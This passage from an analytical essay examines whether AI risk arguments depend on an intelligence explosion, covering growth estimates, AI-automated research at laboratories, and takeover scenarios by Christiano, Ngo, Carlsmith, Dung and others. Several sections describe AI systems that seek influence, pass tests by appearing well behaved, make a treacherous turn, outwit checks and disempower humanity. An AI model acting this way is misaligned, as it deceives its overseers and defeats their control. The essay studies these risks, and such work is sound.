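Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The value for efficiency is the 1.07 above. For capability, Tadepalli gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges of uncertainty. Both versions of r were above 1 in 49 percent of draws, and only the one for capability was in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on how one chooses the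 ranges. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else combined.

These results weaken Thorstad's case for starting from a very low probability. A claim is uncertain but not extraordinary if it depends on whether a poorly measured number is slightly above or below 1. The claim that such growth would continue across several orders of magnitude is stronger, and none of the estimates covers that range.

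### Could computing power be the bottleneck?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Software could supply millions more researchers, but they would have to share the same computers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is well above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is close to 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of research labor and computing, so adding researchers doesn't help without more computers.

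To see how sensitive the outcome is, suppose that labour and computing start out equally important, and that research labour then increases a hundredfold while the computers stay the same:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

The row for 0.5 uses the formula from Thorstad's bottleneck example, but with half of the process impossible to speed up instead of a tenth. No number of additional researchers could then more than double the output.

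Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ using data from AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more computers. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more computing as models get larger, their estimate of σ was about 0. The same limited data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires experiments at full scale.

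Newer work hasn't resolved this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It cites one estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model and names them as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

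Cunningham and colleagues describe another way computing could limit software. Hans Gundlach and colleagues report that software progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5. One explanation is that many improvements only work at large scale, in which case software progress would stall if computers stopped getting larger. Another is that researchers looked for improvements suited to large models because they expected to have larger computers, and would look for different ones if they didn't expect that.

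The forum user calebp, who replied to the Global Priorities Institute summary, had argued that such inputs aren't independent bottlenecks. If data runs short, for example, developers can design programs that learn from less of it or use computing power to produce more. This is a good reason to doubt that any single shortage would stop progress completely, but it doesn't show that developers can substitute one input for another efficiently enough for growth to accelerate.

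The shortage also matters less over longer periods. Models of a software explosion hold the number of computers fixed because they cover only months or a few years. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and revenue from more capable AI can pay for further growth. Of Thorstad's objections, the one about bottlenecks holds up best against a takeoff that happens before anyone can build a new chip factory, but companies can build many factories over the decades Chalmers considers.

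### AI research inside the laboratories

In 2010, and even in 2022, arguments about machines that improve machines were mostly about the future. By 2026, the companies that build the leading models were publishing figures on how much of their own work AI did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

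Anthropic says eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. One reason for caution about such answers is an influential 2025 study by Joel Becker and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI tools made software engineers less productive.

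Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best model made it about three times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is a small example of AI improving the process that produces AI, and the models went well past human performance within a year.

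In another experiment, the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the strong model's performance when it learned from the weak supervisor and its performance when it learned from correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

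Choosing what to work on was still a human strength. To test judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher did. The best model won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The researcher had made a poor choice in every case, so 64 percent doesn't mean the model had better judgment than people in general. The improvement between models is better evidence, although it relies on one Claude model grading others.

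OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher safely. Citing this account, Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. OpenAI also admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Cunningham and colleagues add that the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

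Spending of this kind shows that researchers find the agents useful, but not that returns are high. In the growth model, the agents' work is part of research effort, which is the denominator in the estimate of r. If effort rises steeply while software improves only at its old pace, the estimate falls.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. That would be true if AI did all the research. While people still do part of it, the effect is smaller, and Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much smaller.

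They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Judging by past models, doubling computing power or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that software and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. AI progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each doubling of software doubled research effort. For that to happen, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

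To estimate the actual figure, they start from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. They spread it over 16 points, the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

So each point added about 9 percent, and a doubling of software raised research effort by a little under 50 percent. If each point had added 15 percent, the same progress would have made researchers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

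Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is rough. The staff gave the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, which is neither of the two models, and it was probably too high. But the 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. A slightly better model adds little to research when all models are poor at it, and much more when models can take over whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

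These figures are the closest thing yet to a measurement of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 how large a return a machine gets from reinvesting its improved thinking. By these figures, the return in 2025 and early 2026 was smaller than an acceleration requires.

### Linear gains and the length of tasks

Thorstad's last reason for doubt was that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. The new data confirm the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch index have risen almost in a straight line as computing power has multiplied over many orders of magnitude.

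But their test doesn't depend on whether scores rise linearly or exponentially. If each point adds the same percentage to research effort, steady gains in points mean exponential gains in research effort. A straight line on the index is compatible with accelerating growth if each point adds 15 percent, but not if each adds 9 percent and r equals 1. Thorstad's observation is correct, but to tell whether growth accelerates, we also need a figure for how much each linear gain contributes to further research.

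He also challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to propose a measure of performance that shows steady exponential gains. A serious candidate now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli reports that this length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest its task set could measure.

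Part of this growth came from developers using more computing power. On Tadepalli's figures, task length grew almost sevenfold a year, and better software accounts for a little under half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest amounts to growth of about 2.8-fold a year, while the computing used for training grew four- to fivefold a year. The gains are less than proportional to the growth in computing, as Thorstad would expect, but they are exponential rather than linear.

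Even so, a model that can do two-day tasks is not twice as intelligent as one that can do one-day tasks. Task length may also grow quickly because of small improvements at each step. If a model makes a fatal mistake once an hour on average, halving its error rate doubles the length of task it can finish, though it may be only slightly better at each step. Task length is a useful guide to how much work people can hand over to machines, but it doesn't measure how far above human intelligence a machine is.

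### Which of Chalmers's premises gained support?

Of Chalmers's premises, the extension premise is best supported by the progress of these years. He expected machine learning to be an extendible method, and it has been. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. In two years, the same basic approach raised AI scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, from a few percent to nearly full marks. Anthropic's speed test also gives no sign that a method stops improving at a task once it reaches human performance.

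This also weakens McDermott's doubts about extendible methods. Machine learning has extended much further than its critics expected, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at the level of the most intelligent human.

The amplification premise has gained less support. Machines now help to design their successors, so Good's mechanism is real. But Good said there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines, and Cunningham and colleagues quote him to disagree. In their models, progress can slow even when AI does all the research, if returns diminish quickly enough or some other input runs short. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even if that happens, it wouldn't show that each successor will arrive sooner than the last.

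Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. This is Chalmers's distinction between a self-amplifying capacity G and the other capacities H that we care about. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, because they mostly involve tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but think an advanced narrow system might discover better ways of learning that lead to broad progress.

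An acceleration could also be brief. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI might exhaust improvements of this kind within months and then have to wait for progress on parts of the problem that it is worse at. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A growth spurt would look like the start of an explosion while it lasted, so a year of accelerating progress would not confirm Chalmers's third premise.

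### What nobody has measured

Much of the uncertainty exists because the companies don't publish the relevant figures. Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how fast software efficiency has grown inside the laboratories since 2024, how each laboratory divides its research spending between staff, experiments, data and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much of the budget goes to running AI agents for research. Productivity surveys rely on people's guesses, and a randomised experiment that compares teams given better models with teams given worse ones would be more reliable.

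Better data from 2026 also couldn't fix a limit in Tadepalli's model. If an AI learned to pick research directions more wisely than any person could, the model would treat this only as doing one existing task more efficiently. It therefore can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgment, which is the kind Good and Chalmers had in mind. All the existing estimates come from systems that were at or below the human level in at least some important parts of research. Chalmers's argument needs returns to stay high for dozens of generations beyond that level, where there has so far been nothing to measure.

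## Which later risk arguments do without an explosion?

Between 2018 and 2025, several AI risk researchers published arguments designed not to depend on how well intelligence keeps improving beyond the human level. In these arguments, AI becomes dangerous because it is fast, because there are many copies of it, or because people have handed it so much of the economy. Some of these researchers still expect an intelligence explosion, but their conclusions don't depend on one.

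### Doubts from inside the field

Ben Garfinkel worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Garfinkel (2018) described a standard disaster scenario in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). In this scenario, a single AI system quickly makes a massive jump in ability. Its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended and can't stop. Garfinkel found this scenario mainly in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and listed Good and Chalmers among those who had raised similar concerns more briefly.

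He wasn't convinced that such jumps were plausible. He also thought the story had the order of events backwards, because it has someone giving a goal to a finished superintelligence. Machine learning developers supply the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes more capable under its influence. He also wasn't sure that human preferences would be too subtle for a machine to learn, since machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody could write down the rules. He still considered AI safety one of the most promising things to work on, partly because fewer than a hundred people were working on it with the very long term in mind.

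Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separates the claim that human-level AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that its abilities will explode afterwards. People had tended to treat the two as one. Only the second is Good's idea. If human-level AI emerges gradually, people may have years to deal with its dangers before any explosion begins.

Tom Adamczewski, who worked at the same institute, concluded in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that the older case in *Superintelligence* relies on a jump in three places: to give a single system a decisive strategic advantage, to rule out solving the problem by trial and error, and to make a treacherous turn likely. The reasoning for the last is that gradual progress would first produce weaker systems that try to deceive people and get caught. That would give people a warning, though they might not act on it.

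Adamczewski wrote this in February 2019 and published it that May, three and a half years before Thorstad's working paper. Garfinkel gave his talk four years before Thorstad's paper. So AI risk researchers had noticed that their arguments depended on a sudden rise well before a philosopher published a detailed attack on the growth assumptions. But their doubts were slightly different from Thorstad's. They questioned whether one system would leap ahead of all the others, while he questioned whether intelligence would keep growing until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Either could happen without the other, since steady growth could reach that level without any system leaping ahead, and a system that did leap ahead could still stop far short of it.

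### A change of reasons

If people keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change, they may have started from the conclusion. Garfinkel called this shift in reasons "justification drift" and compared it to a warning light on a car's dashboard. The philosopher William MacAskill later said something similar in a podcast interview, that many of the most prominent people were no longer pushing Bostrom's arguments.

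*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that less had changed than MacAskill thought. By Good's reasoning, a machine that is better than people at everything relevant is sufficient for very fast progress. Researchers had changed their minds about what happens on the way to such a machine, which Good's reasoning doesn't cover. The essay quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, who said there was rough agreement in the field that by the time there is human-level AI, "progress has probably exploded".

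There is also evidence that the reasons had been varied for some time. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, identifies at least six serious arguments. Ngo had thought they were all aspects of one idea until he noticed that a person could believe any one of them without believing the rest. A field's reasons should change somewhat when its technology changes as much as AI did between 2008 and 2019. Still, the older arguments' credibility doesn't carry over to the newer ones, and Adamczewski complained that these had been worked out in much less detail.

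### How slow is a slow takeoff?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that single technological advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. It considered the arguments that AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

Christiano argued in a 2018 blog post that AI progress would be gradual. He reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI would have almost as much impact. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be able to speed up AI research a little before it can speed it up enormously.

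The LessWrong essay describes two kinds of exception. Aeroplanes appeared suddenly because hardly anyone was working on them, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons appeared suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't start until everything is in place. Lack of effort can't explain a jump in AI, which attracts enormous investment. Someone who expects a jump therefore has to show that AI resembles nuclear weapons, and that there is some threshold beyond which self-improvement no longer dies out.

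"Slow" is a misleading word for what Christiano expects. According to AI Impacts, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual rate of about 3 percent. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so Christiano's would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano gave up the idea that the world will look ordinary until one machine suddenly takes it over.

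### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like*, which Christiano published in March 2019, begins by rejecting the image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. It then describes two other ways to lose control. The first goes roughly like this:

1. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, because a system can try huge numbers of strategies and keep what works.
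2. Companies, governments and police forces will use it to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.
3. The stand-ins will come apart from the real goals. Police, for example, could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.
4. People will correct such failures at first, but the systems will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will hand the corrections to more systems of the same kind.
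5. Countries that hold back will fall behind economically and militarily.
6. So people will gradually lose the ability to steer society.

The danger comes from competition and from using such systems everywhere, and none of them has to seek power or be generally superintelligent. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Institutions have always chased bad measures, and people have often noticed and replaced those measures. Christiano admits that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that people would in fact be getting richer for a while. He explains why corrections might stop working, but doesn't establish that they will. It is much easier to tell whether an advertisement made somebody buy something than whether a policy made a society wiser.

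The second failure does involve machines with aims of their own:

1. Developers train AI by searching through many possible systems and keeping the ones that perform well.
2. Some of these systems may seek influence for its own sake. They will also perform well, because performing well is how a system gains influence.
3. Tests for good behaviour will favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved.
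4. People will come to depend on automated systems until they could no longer recover if many failed at once.
5. From then on, influence-seeking systems gain more by defecting than by cooperating.
6. A war, disaster or cyberattack will then set off a cascade of failures, and people will lose control permanently.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals would lead a machine to seek influence, while few would match what its designers intended. But developers build a system through many small changes, so it might already be roughly doing the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thinks it "very plausible" that the problem would arise by default. The systems need to understand enough to outwit the checks on them, and in this scenario they gain power by being useful.

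Christiano says both problems get worse if progress is fast, and that with a fast enough takeoff they would happen inside a single laboratory instead of across the world. But he is "scared even if we have several years." In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he told the audience that they could drop almost any one of the factors he listed and some risk would remain.

Readers of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* disagreed about how much time people would need to prevent a catastrophe. One thought only a very strong discontinuity could produce a single moment of existential catastrophe, because otherwise people would see small accidents and fix their causes. Another was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident the shorter the takeoff. The second reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning AI research and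 others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help.

According to another comment there, a gradual takeoff without an explosion makes it unlikely that one machine will get far enough ahead of the next most capable machine to dominate. But machines in general could still get far enough ahead of people to displace them.

### The second species

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, tried to write the most compelling case he could, because he found the early work hard to apply to modern machine learning and the recent work scattered and brief. His argument has four premises:

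1. People will build AIs that are more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain power and control over the future.

He calls this the "second species" argument. Humans control the world more than any other species because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If machines become better at those things and don't obey humans, humanity would be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

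This argument assumes more capability than any of the other later ones, since its machines are supposed to be much more intelligent than people. Ngo gives three routes to that level. People could copy an AI many times and have the copies work together, the AIs could learn from one another as people do through culture, or they could improve the process that trains them. Only the third is Good's mechanism. Human history gives some support to the other two, because people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and our power has grown since then mostly through greater numbers and shared knowledge. That growth took a very long time, though, so Ngo would need to explain why machines could repeat it much faster. A large part of the explanation is that copying a program takes minutes, while raising a person takes twenty years.

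In one of Ngo's two scenarios, a single system seizes control through technological breakthroughs. In the other, many misaligned systems gain influence until together they have more than people and any aligned systems do. Whether either happens, and which, depends partly on how fast AI develops, but also on how well people understand the systems, how cautiously they deploy them and how well governments coordinate.

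Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote a much longer report on power-seeking AI, has a two-line version of the species argument: such machines would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. Carlsmith says it is "very far from airtight logic". It does not explain why the second species would want something incompatible with our survival, which Ngo's second and third premises are meant to do.

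### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith circulated his report in 2021, a year before Thorstad's working paper. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

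| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some will seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% |
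| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent

No premise mentions an explosion, and the machines could be worse than people at many things. An explosion would make the first premise more likely to come true by 2070. It would also make the fifth more likely, because people would have less time to respond. But systems might also prevail over people, as the fifth premise describes, because there are a great many of them or because people have connected them so widely.

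In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the first probability to 80 percent and the third and fifth to 50 percent each, for example, is enough to double the result to about 10 percent. The exact figure therefore means very little, but giving each step its own probability lets a critic say which number is too high and by how much. Carlsmith has since written that it is better to say "oops" and change an estimate than to stay consistent with an old one, and that he has been doing this himself on various questions.

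### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

Leonard Dung, the philosopher who later questioned whether Cappelen and colleagues had covered every way to survive, published a deductive argument in 2024. He complained that critics of AI risk had no clear target, because most of the discussion was on blogs and forums, and he wanted to give them one. His argument can be shortened as follows:

1. By 2100, people will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
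2. If they are capable of building it, they will.
3. If they build such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it won't try to do what its designers want.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

So humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100, most likely through extinction.

Dung says the first premise doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence might arrive slowly, and he doesn't think the argument needs it. Like Carlsmith in his report, he thinks AI could be dangerous enough if it surpassed people in some of the fields that confer power. It would also think faster than people, never tire and coordinate almost instantly. Anyone with enough computers to train such a system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and people might give it access to infrastructure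 or weapons. Dung lists self-improvement as a further factor that would strengthen the case.

To show that such AI is feasible by 2100, he relies mostly on larger models trained with more computing power. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. If it kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has recently, that increase would take only about 15 years, but nobody knows how long such growth can last.

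The second premise rests on commercial and military competition, and on the tendency of new methods and cheap computing to spread. That also supports the third premise, since every developer would have to succeed. Suppose that twenty developers build such systems and each independently has a 95 percent chance of aligning its own. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

Like Bostrom, Dung expects a treacherous turn, so developers would have to get it right on the first attempt.

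The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because by "capable of disempowering humanity" Dung means that the AI would succeed if it tried. The hard question therefore falls under the first premise, since an AI that could defeat people on their own might not be able to defeat people who had nineteen aligned systems of similar ability on their side. This problem did not arise in the older argument, where an explosion put one machine far ahead of the others. Dung argues that aligned systems would protect us only if alignment is fairly easy, lessons from weaker systems carry over to dangerous ones, the first developer is responsible, and its AI can stop or defeat everyone else's. He thinks it relatively unlikely that all of this will be true. Readers who are more optimistic about defence should give the first premise a lower probability.

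He also considers whether machines might have messy minds like ours, full of competing drives, and so be reluctant to take over. He replies that messiness would make their goals hard to predict but wouldn't make the machines friendly, and that current training methods seem to produce systems that optimise for one thing. The second reply is more doubtful, because a system rewarded for a result doesn't necessarily adopt that result as its only goal.

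### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), go further than Christiano's first scenario in removing the hostile machine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and pass on ideas.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
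3. Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute.
4. As institutions come to depend less on people, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to object. A strike achieves nothing if machines do the work.
5. The institutions affect one another, so people can't count on one to correct the rest. Wealth from automated companies, for instance, can buy influence over the laws that are supposed to restrain them.
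6. So humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future, which would be an existential catastrophe.

This argument requires AI good enough to replace people across most of the economy and government, but the AI can improve in small steps, and no system has to deceive anyone or seek power. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because a government has less reason to listen to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes.

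One could object that AI systems will still have owners. If the systems obey them, the owners could stop the process, or voters could make the owners share the proceeds while votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who keeps people in charge for those people's sake will lose ground to competitors who don't. But this argument better supports the claim that most people will lose influence than the claim that everyone will. A few owners might remain firmly in control, which would be terrible for everyone else but is a different outcome.

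The arguments differ in how much they assume about the machines:

| Argument | Where the danger comes from | How capable AI has to be | Must AI seek power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first failure | Wide use, competition | Better than people at reaching measurable targets | No |
| Christiano's second failure | Dependence on systems that fail together | Able to outwit the checks on it | Yes |
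| Ngo | Copies, shared learning or self-improvement | Much more intelligent than people | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Skills that confer power, incentives to deploy | Better than the best people at some of those skills | Yes |
| Dung | Speed, copies, many developers | Better than people in some powerful fields | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition to replace people | Able to do most human work | No |

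Only Ngo assumes anything close to Chalmers's AI++. The two arguments that don't involve power-seeking machines also don't rely on the disputed claim of instrumental convergence, but they depend more on claims about how institutions behave.

Adamczewski also mentions risks that don't involve misaligned goals, such as misuse of AI and war between great powers. These don't need an explosion either, but he judges that they would rarely be existential.

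### Those who still expect an explosion

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research. By early 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit the initial speedup in progress to about fourfold, but better models keep raising the rate, and superintelligence arrives within a year. In one ending, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

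The scenario's dates require an explosion, but it is less clear whether its danger does. The AI's bad goals come from training, and the company's recklessness comes from a race with China, so both could exist even if AI advanced more slowly. Kokotajlo himself argued in a 2019 post that a gradual takeoff could still give one group a decisive strategic advantage. But the good ending depends on people gaining time, which suggests that slower progress would considerably improve the odds of a good outcome.

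Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. As stated, the claim doesn't depend on whether the superintelligence comes from an explosion or from decades of engineering. In the book's main story, an AI at first avoids making itself smarter because it can't be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals, and it gains power by other means.

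Yudkowsky had put less weight on self-improvement for some time. In a 2017 passage that the LessWrong essay quotes, he called it "only one input" into how a system's abilities grow, and pointed out that programs had recently become much better at Go without improving themselves. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of the case for extinction risk, gives machines' advantages in speed and memory before it mentions Good's explosion, which it says self-improvement "can" create.

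Even so, rapid improvement would support another part of the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one attempt, because methods that worked on machines too weak to kill us may fail on the first machine that can. This could be true however slowly AI improves. But if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, what people learn from one is more likely to apply to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think the problem changes once a machine can kill us, and a sudden leap in capability would be the simplest one. Without it, they have to rely on the idea that a machine behaves differently once it could overpower us.

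MacAskill, who had remarked on the move away from Bostrom's arguments, later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper predicts an explosion but treats takeover by misaligned AI as only one of many resulting problems. Others include new weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms, and a takeover by the people who control the superintelligence. Even if every machine followed its instructions exactly, the explosion would be dangerous in these cases because it would bring many new technologies at once, leaving governments very little time to adapt to each.

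## Does refuting the explosion refute the case for AI risk?

Refuting the intelligence explosion would badly damage one famous argument for AI risk. Most of the later arguments would survive with somewhat less support. Thorstad draws a similar conclusion at the end of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but he thinks defenders of the later arguments still have a lot to prove.

### What Thorstad infers

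Thorstad attributes the best-known argument for existential risk from AI to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He builds it from the singularity hypothesis, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, roughly as follows:

1. Self-improving AI will quickly become superintelligent.
2. Because this happens quickly, one project will probably get so far ahead that its machine can impose its will on everyone else.
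3. By the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the machine may well want things that are bad for us.
4. So unless people take significant corrective measures, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom calls the outcome of the second step a "singleton", a world in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. Thorstad argues that doubts about the first step weaken the second, because a slower rise gives rivals time to compete and a machine with a smaller lead may lack the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom expects it to have.

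This inference is sound, and Thorstad doesn't extend it to the conclusion that AI is safe. He commends Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales for trying to build arguments that avoid the singularity hypothesis, then describes three difficulties that those arguments face but the original didn't. The Global Priorities Institute summary is also conditional. According to it, doubts about the explosion can be expected to affect the priority of AI risk at least insofar as people's concern comes from something like the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument.

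### What each argument needs

In the table below, "fast growth" means a rise from about human level to far above it within months or a few years. Thorstad grants human-level AI for the sake of argument, so his evidence doesn't apply to that column. It counts most directly against fast growth, and so indirectly against dominance by one system. It counts only partly against superintelligence, because steady growth could still produce it in decades.

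| Argument | Human-level AI? | Superintelligence? | Fast growth? | One dominant system? | What Thorstad's growth evidence touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but human-level AI |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but human-level AI |
| Christiano's first failure | For some tasks | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Christiano's second failure | For many tasks | No | No | No | Nothing |
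| Ngo, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Superintelligence, in part |
| Carlsmith | Above it, for some tasks | No | No | No | Nothing directly |
| Dung, 2024 | Above it, in some fields | No | No | No | Nothing directly |
| Kulveit and colleagues | For most work | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not as stated | Not as stated | Superintelligence, in part |

Only the two oldest arguments need fast growth and a single dominant system. Similarly, one step of the case in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is that machines with bad goals could take control of the future, and an explosion is just one of several things that could support it. Carlsmith writes in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that some people treat a sudden takeoff as essential to the argument, but that he doesn't.

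A "no" in the table means the argument can work without the item, though the item may still be relevant. For example, an explosion would make several of Carlsmith's premises more probable. Bales and colleagues add that an explosion could result from power-seeking as well as cause it, since a machine might improve itself to reach its goals.

### Can AI take over without a leader?

The first difficulty Thorstad raises for the later arguments is that slower growth makes it harder for AI to form a singleton, because other projects have time to compete for power and people have time to learn about the systems and react.

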